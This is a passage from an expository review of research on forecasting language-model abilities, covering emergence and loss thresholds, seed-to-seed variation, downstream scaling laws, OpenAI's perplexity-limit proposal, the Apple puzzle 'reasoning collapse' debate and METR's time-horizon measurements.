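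Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam collections by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous score. It too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect knowledge of the questions. If questions have four options and each is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and the models reached those only after the loss had fallen below about 2.2.

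Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four BIG-bench tasks and found that only the largest model beat uniform guessing. That would make those tasks evidence for emergence. This result is less certain than their own measurements because they had to guess how Schaeffer's group had normalized the scores.

The curves bend upward at the threshold but don't jump, so the change is milder than the word "sudden" suggests. An ability that stays at zero and then grows gradually is still hard to forecast from below the threshold. Part of the bend may come from the test format. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which MMLU scores jumped once a model had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. But format can't explain everything Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. The researchers suggest that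 the tests differ in difficulty, since RACE supplies an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university and professional courses.

A loss threshold also explains why the jumps showed up in plots against model size. With the amount of text fixed, the scaling law for loss is L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, it appears in models larger than

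N* = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

So a developer who knew η could forecast the size at which the ability would appear, but developers can learn η only after some model has passed it. The 2.2 figure also can't be applied to other models, because it depends on the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.

### Two clusters of training runs

Arguments about emergence usually treat the score of one model as typical of its size. Zhao and colleagues checked this by training the same model many times with different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the random starting values of the parameters and the random order of the training data. Most scaling studies train one model per size, so they can't show how much the seed matters.

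In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them out of distribution on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the copies split into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful copies and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one particular size.

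These can all be true at once. Suppose successful copies score 90%, failed copies score 5%, and the share of successes rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, although no copy scores close to either average, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like emergence, and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse, which looks like the ability vanishing. In a second task, which involved counting, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a sharp breakthrough and another an almost straight line.

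So a smooth average can hide a split between models that have an ability and models that lack it. An average can also jump as if every model had gained an ability when only some have. In a grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a shortcut based on word order, and were then tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. When 10% of the other training sentences were of a kind that favors the correct rule, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80%, but some copies scored 80–100% while others stayed at zero. In the counting task, the average fell over some range of sizes because fewer copies succeeded, though the successful ones kept getting better.

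To check whether strict scoring had caused the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score for addition with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This loss changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The two clusters remained, so the p^k argument can't explain them.

One change in these experiments really was abrupt. Single-layer models never learned to add numbers longer than those they had practiced, however wide the models were, even when they were perfect at the practiced lengths. At three layers, a cluster of highly successful copies appeared, though most copies succeeded only at larger sizes. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that models of that size cannot learn the task, and anyone using small models to rule out a dangerous ability would need to train several copies.

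The evidence for larger language models is less direct. Training dozens of them from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two trained models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the final layers 80 times, and trained each version further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not give valid answers. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture, all versions scored roughly at the guessing level or better. The larger model did so consistently at 10%.

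The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). General training loss formed one smooth cluster across the same 80 versions. Forecasts from average loss fail in this situation because the runs look alike on the overall measure but differ sharply on the task. But these models were relearning how to use knowledge they already had, and it remains unknown how much the seed matters for a frontier model trained from scratch.

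The choice of metric explains only some jumps. A jump that disappears under a graded score was a measurement artifact. But if the bend or the clusters remain, the assumption that every ability improves in step with average loss is false, which is a real limit of scaling theory.

### How well loss forecasts ability

A downstream scaling law uses a model's pretraining loss to predict its score on a downstream task, meaning one it meets after pretraining. In the favorable cases, a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, makes the relation a straight line that is easy to extend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this happens by sorting the curves for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues by shape. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed a predictable line. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed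 direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose sharply in an S-shape.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tests, and some irregular curves depend on the setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study. The curve for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, changed direction in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too close together, but showed one in the first, which covered a wider range of losses. Better tests would therefore improve some forecasts, but a developer planning one expensive run with one setup still can't tell in advance which tasks will scale predictably.

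The text used to measure loss also matters. Developers who compare models trained on different data need a common validation corpus, which is text set aside for measuring loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than C4 models when loss was measured on web text, but at a lower loss when it was measured on computer code. On another task, HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve relating loss to score with one validation corpus and separate curves with the other.

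Loss and capability are much more tightly related when the pretraining data stay the same. Du and colleagues' models shared the same data, and those with equal loss had nearly equal scores regardless of size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They cite 2025 work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the correspondence holds across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the data do not change.

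Because of this correspondence, a developer who has tested one model knows roughly what another model with the same data and the same loss can do. But the correspondence alone doesn't indicate what a model will do if its loss is lower than that of any model tested before.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Several studies from 2026 tried to improve on extending a curve of average loss. They differ in what they predicted and how far they went beyond the models already measured.

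Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. They fed the solution to the model and recorded, at each token, the probability the model gave the expert's next token, that token's rank among the model's predictions, and the model's uncertainty. A model too weak to solve a problem alone may still predict the right next step, so these measurements can show progress while the test score is still at chance.

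They tried this on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, a public seven-billion-parameter model. Using only copies from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for a forecast from compute. The advantage varied a lot between tests. On HellaSwag the error was 0.3 points, against 9.4 for the loss forecast, but on an easy science test it was 4.9 points, against 0.1 for the loss forecast. The final model already existed, so this was a test on held-back data rather than a prediction of an unknown result. It also covered a longer run of one model rather than a larger model.

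Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests. The models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and came from different families with different training data. Loss on general web text predicted the ranking poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). A combination of the expert-solution measurements reached 0.81 on tests the researchers had not used to choose it.

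Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used thousands of public models that had been trained further after pretraining. For each test, they used models from one period to fit an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models at each level of compute should stay below, then checked the boundary on models from the next period. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. On competition mathematics, new models kept exceeding the boundary.

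This is a modest success. The S-shaped boundary missed the target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they were forecasting how training methods would improve over the next few months. In mathematics, those improvements were larger than they forecast. Their results provide little evidence about abilities at a scale nobody has reached.

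The strictest forecasts concern the smallest models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. In small language models, this ability appears abruptly during training. It relies on a simpler component that looks at the previous token, and Howe used the formation of that component as an early warning.

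In 30 training runs of a two-layer model on an artificial language, the component formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the way through training. Howe then published a prediction rule before training new models to test it. The rule predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the component's score reached 0.10. The prediction was correct in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new language. A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

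Howe also looked for conditions that would break the rule and found two. The first was a smaller learning rate or batch size, since halving either more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the component formed, then succeeded in all five runs of a further blind test. The second was a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. There, the component formed in all ten runs that Howe had designed so that induction could not develop. Avoiding these false alarms required a second signal, based on the model's behavior.

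These results show that researchers can predict an ability that appears abruptly if they know which internal component it depends on. They don't know this for most abilities of large models, such as finding a security flaw or proving a theorem.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues are more optimistic about small experiments, but for predicting loss rather than abilities. They fitted a loss law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They could see no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 the law was accurate. Their conclusions about abilities assume that loss corresponds to capability, so the approach is useful for choosing a better design on fixed data but can't predict what new abilities a much larger model will have.

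### Limiting capability by perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based a proposal to restrain AI development partly on the link between loss and ability. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The "log-perplexity" that Pachocki reports is the loss.

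On OpenAI's main evaluation data, which are its own computer code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Because these losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, they can't be compared with the losses near 2 for Chinchilla and Gopher.

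The argument for using loss as a measure is that it has stayed useful after models outgrew individual tests. Tests that suited GPT-2 were largely solved by the time of GPT-4, but better prediction of text continued to bring new abilities. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be. By the same account, it was not clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the losses where they did. The proposal therefore uses loss as a warning that some new ability is likely. The evidence supports this weaker use better than it supports using loss to forecast a particular ability.

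A common limit would also have to work across companies that train on different data, and the evidence for that is much less favorable. The poor ranking of the 18 reasoning models and the reversal on CoQA both suggest that models from different companies can have the same loss but quite different abilities. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection and that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

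OpenAI's own history shows a larger gap. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the published loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki also lists this weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

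Nobody knows where the floor of the loss curve is or how close current models are to it, so it is hard to decide where to set a limit. OpenAI expects that as loss approaches the floor, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in ability. If so, equal reductions in loss would not add equal amounts of risk. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the proposal and said that perplexity should be used "alongside other evaluations."

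Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. A company that had reached a limit on loss could therefore use that stage to keep making its models more capable without changing its reported loss.

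## Long tasks and the claim that reasoning collapses

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models can attempt much longer tasks than earlier ones, but longer tasks have more places to go wrong. According to one simple theory, success should fall exponentially with the number of steps. Researchers at Apple reported a worse result in 2025, finding that accuracy collapses completely beyond a certain difficulty. Yet between early 2025 and late 2026, AI agents progressed from software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour to ones that take more than a day.

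### How errors add up

The theory assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability q, that the steps are independent, and that one uncorrected error makes the whole task fail. A task of T steps then succeeds with probability q^T. The same multiplication makes all-or-nothing scores jump as models improve, but here the model stays fixed and the task gets longer.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient example. A stack of n disks, largest at the bottom, must go from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to spare and no disk ever resting on a smaller one. The solver has to move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it, so each extra disk slightly more than doubles the work. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. For a solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right, the theory gives:

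| Disks | Moves | No errors corrected | Nine in ten errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 6 in 10^15 | 4% |

The last column is for a solver that corrects most of its mistakes, leaving only one uncorrected error per 10,000 moves. Its chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of moves, but takes ten times as many moves to fall as far as in the third column. Checking the finished answer also helps. If the solver in the third column could recognize a bad ten-disk solution and start again, it would have an 89% chance of producing a good one within five attempts.

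In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) notes that earlier researchers used this kind of argument to claim a fundamental limit on scaling language models, and objects that it assumes models can't recognize and adapt to their own limitations. The formula also gives reason for optimism. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance of success drops to one half after about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can manage. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a short test, but it raises the 50% point from 69 steps to 693.

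A constant error rate is a strong assumption. If a model loses track of where it is in a long solution, its error rate rises and success falls faster than the formula predicts. If some attempts are more reliable than others, success falls more slowly. Suppose the error rate is 0.01% in half of the attempts and 0.19% in the other half. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of solving ten disks rises from 36% to 52%. A falling accuracy curve therefore supports the claim that reasoning collapses only if accuracy falls faster than accumulated errors would explain.

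### Apple's puzzle study

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The researchers preferred puzzles to standard mathematics tests because models may have seen the test questions in training.

- Tower of Hanoi, as above. Longer solutions also counted, provided that every move was legal.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other color. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
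- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for up to three pairs and three people for more.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested o3-mini at two levels of effort, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles. It also compared the Claude and DeepSeek models with versions that don't reason at length. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each result is based on 25 attempts. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

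On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models at first wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had mostly used only a small part of their token budget. This drop was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude usually reached a correct solution early in its written reasoning and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the solution late, and past the point of collapse it found none.

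Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities. But a constant error rate per move would produce part of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.67% per move. At that rate it should solve the nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, only 3.3% of the time, and there is about a 40% chance that 25 attempts would all fail. R1 did fail at nine disks. The drop looks sudden on a plot of accuracy against the number of disks because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

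The same theory explains a result that surprised Shojaee and colleagues. Models given the method for solving Tower of Hanoi in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size. If the errors come from carrying out hundreds of moves rather than from not knowing the method, supplying the method should change little. They found the same on Checker Jumping, but the method supplied there was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so following it was still a lot of work.

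River Crossing fits the theory less well. With three pairs, the shortest solution has only 11 moves. At R1's error rate on Tower of Hanoi, a model should get through 11 moves about 93% of the time. Yet the tested models mostly failed, and Claude's first bad move came as early as the fourth. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models may have had few to train on. A constant error rate doesn't explain the shrinking effort either.

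### Three objections to the study

Lawsen's comment appeared in the same month as the Apple study, and Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment makes three main objections, some stronger than others.

One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the answer takes roughly 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the solution for thirteen disks, so failures from that size upward are measurement artifacts. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped every puzzle with more than twelve disks. The results for twelve disks are also doubtful, because the instructions required the model to include the full list of moves in its reasoning as well as in the answer, and two copies would exceed the limit. At eight disks, where the models started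 having trouble, two copies would use less than a tenth of the limit.

Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that models cut their answers short. When one person tried to repeat the experiment, a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. If this were the main cause, the failed answers should be correct up to the point where they stop. But Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the lists, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

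They also tested whether random token selection caused the errors by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks, one size earlier than before. But Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle of each size, and without randomness every attempt comes out nearly the same, so 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one. In Blocks World with four blocks, R1's accuracy was 44.1% with randomness and collapsed without it, which can easily happen when the score depends on a single attempt.

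Lawsen's second objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, is clearly right. A boat that holds two people can carry at most three pairs across, and a boat that holds three can carry at most five. Only a boat that holds four or more can carry any number. Apple's original tests included puzzles with a boat for three and more than five pairs. Every model scored zero on these, as any answer would have, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed them. But Lawsen goes too far in claiming that models were marked down for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were impossible, because the comment includes no outputs that show this. The objection also doesn't explain the failures at three pairs, since that puzzle has a solution.

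The last objection is about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of asking for the 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. The models evidently knew the method, but the program is a standard programming exercise, and a computer carries out the moves. The result therefore doesn't test whether the models can execute the method by hand, which the Apple study found they do unreliably. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how "reasoning" is defined. For a practical task, an agent that can run its own program doesn't need to write out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would defeat the purpose of their test, much as a calculator would in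 an exam on doing integrals by hand.

### The replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials for each setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation.

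Their conclusion that the model has an intrinsic weakness in complex reasoning is harder to support. If each move has a fixed chance of going wrong, splitting 255 moves into many short requests doesn't change the chance of an error somewhere in the sequence. Stepwise prompting rules out a shortage of space as the cause of failure, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to plan or just accumulated errors.

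A second experiment does suggest trouble with planning. Two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, and they began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials, they made only legal moves but went back and forth between positions indefinitely without reaching the goal. A theory based on counting wrong moves doesn't cover these failures, because every move was legal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that the number of tokens per request dropped once Tower of Hanoi became too hard, as in Apple's study. They interpret this as the model implicitly recognizing that it can't solve the puzzle. The two cooperating copies of the model kept writing at length on puzzles they couldn't solve, so the drop depends on the setup. These experiments don't show that the shorter reasoning causes the failures.

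The results on River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini did well with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes about 200 moves. This puzzle is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across. The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat that holds two, although the models Apple tested had mostly failed to get three pairs across with it. That failure was real, but it was a limit of particular models or prompts, not of reasoning models in general.

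These experiments support a narrower claim than "reasoning collapses". In 2025, leading models couldn't reliably write out a few hundred Tower of Hanoi moves, even when they knew the method. The Tower of Hanoi results for thirteen or more disks, and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, were measurement artifacts. The rest of the decline on Tower of Hanoi is roughly what accumulated errors would produce. Difficulty on River Crossing depends more on how tightly the rules constrain each move than on the number of moves.

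### Limiting the length of answers

Long answers and wrong answers tend to occur together on hard problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested whether the length causes the errors by making models give shorter answers to ordinary test questions.

Hakim gave 1,485 questions from five tests to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the questions, the small models did better than the large ones, by 28.4 percentage points on average. Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes because their answers were too long, and tried new prompts on those 115 questions with three small and four large models. One prompt limited answers to 50 words for mathematical questions and ten words for reading questions.

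The shorter answers raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%, shrinking the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The ranking reversed on two of the tests. Small models had led by 13.1 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but large models now led by 7.7. On the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exams, a 27.3-point lead for small models became a 15.9-point lead for large ones. On BoolQ, where the answer depends on a passage of text, the gap widened slightly.

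The intervention tests the cause better than another correlation would, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Both reversals come from few questions, 13 from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. Two of the four "large" models have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the 70 billion that Hakim used to define large models in the main analysis. Hakim also picked these questions because the large models had done badly on them, and some of those bad results were probably accidents of wording. Almost any new prompt might therefore have raised accuracy somewhat, even without a word limit. Testing a reworded prompt without limiting length would have measured this effect.

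Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the chosen large models were especially prone to long answers. The experiments also always used the most probable token, which may exaggerate wordiness. On these questions, the large models wrote 59% more tokens than the small ones but slightly fewer identifiable reasoning steps (9.1 against 10.5), so the explanation can't simply be that more steps mean more errors. The word limit changed accuracy, at least on GSM8K and the MMLU questions, but it is still unclear how extra words lead to wrong answers. The result does establish that a ranking of models by size can depend on a prompt assumed to be neutral.

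### METR's time horizon

Puzzles show where models fail on one repetitive kind of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses more varied tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures their length by the time a skilled person needs rather than the number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

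To estimate it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, to the results. In terms of the human time t, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives the horizon h and the steepness β. When t equals h, P is one half. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

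The curve differs from the constant-error theory mainly on long tasks. If human time is proportional to the number of steps, and taking β = 1 for illustration, the two give these chances of success:

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 91% |
| One quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
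| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% |

The two curves barely differ on short tasks, so telling which is right requires tasks well beyond the horizon. However, METR's repeated attempts show that random errors aren't the main reason for failure. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. For most of these tasks, then, GPT-5 either could do the task or couldn't, for reasons other than the task's length.

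In METR's original measurements, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, had a horizon of about an hour in the revised measurements that METR (2026) published in January. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR first measured in December 2025, reached 320 minutes.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published for METR on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Under the constant-error theory, a tenfold longer horizon requires a tenfold lower rate of uncorrected errors. These results rule out reading the Apple study as evidence of a fixed limit on the length of task a language model can do, though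 the tasks are very different and the agents can use tools, such as running their own code.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR also says in the full title of its November report that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that there are too few tasks that strong models fail. The set that METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had human timings for just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

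Suppose that the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and that a model solves 80% of them. With the logistic curve, the horizon is 64 hours if β is 1 and 32 hours if β is 2. With a constant error rate, it is about 50 hours. All three figures are extrapolations that depend on the choice of curve, and the data can't be used to tell which is right if no task is long enough for the model to fail half the time.

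Chance makes the problem worse. If there are only five 16-hour tasks and the model solves four, the curve with β = 1 gives a horizon of 64 hours. It gives 24 hours if the model solves three. If the model solves all five, these tasks set no upper limit on the horizon. An actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, which reduces these swings, but the upper end of the estimate still depends on a few results.

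METR's published uncertainty ranges show this. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the estimate rose to 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The 27-hour figure in November comes from a harder set of tasks that METR built to raise this ceiling.

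Adding new tasks creates a further difficulty, because the measured doubling time of horizons depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the new set better, so not all of this change is error.

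Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in the revised data, so some of the later growth in horizons came from crossing this easy range.

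The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together and leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that varies with task length could change the growth rate. For instance, if METR's strongest professionals tended to take the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check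 whether this happened.

Longer tests are possible but require a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 40 tasks of 30 hours would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and the horizon might have doubled several times by the time the work was finished.

Adding harder tasks also doesn't help if nobody can score the answers automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports some results from METR's November tests, which included work that depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models had improved on hard-to-score tasks too, but a time horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers can't be applied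 to those tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures are far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas much real work depends on knowledge of an existing project. OpenAI's agents also succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

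These rates also allow a rough check of the constant-error theory outside puzzles. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, the theory predicts that they will complete 0.46², or 21%, of tasks twice as long. They completed 35%. In March, they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which the theory predicts 5%. Success fell more slowly with length than the theory predicts, as would be expected if agents can do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, though the longer tasks may have been of an easier kind.

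## Predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data from accuracy on familiar data

Forecasts based on METR's time horizons would have overestimated how often agents complete everyday research tasks at OpenAI, partly because METR's tasks are of a different kind. Developers face this problem whenever they test a model on one population of examples and use it on another. For example, a hospital that buys a scan classifier knows how accurate it was on the developer's patients, but wants to predict its accuracy on the hospital's own patients.

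Learning theory's guarantee about accuracy on unfamiliar data is usually too weak to be useful. Experiments have produced a much more precise rule for predicting that accuracy, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

### What theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended the standard single-distribution guarantees to two distributions: a source, which supplies the labeled training data, and a target, where people will use the model. For tasks with two possible labels, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, their bound is

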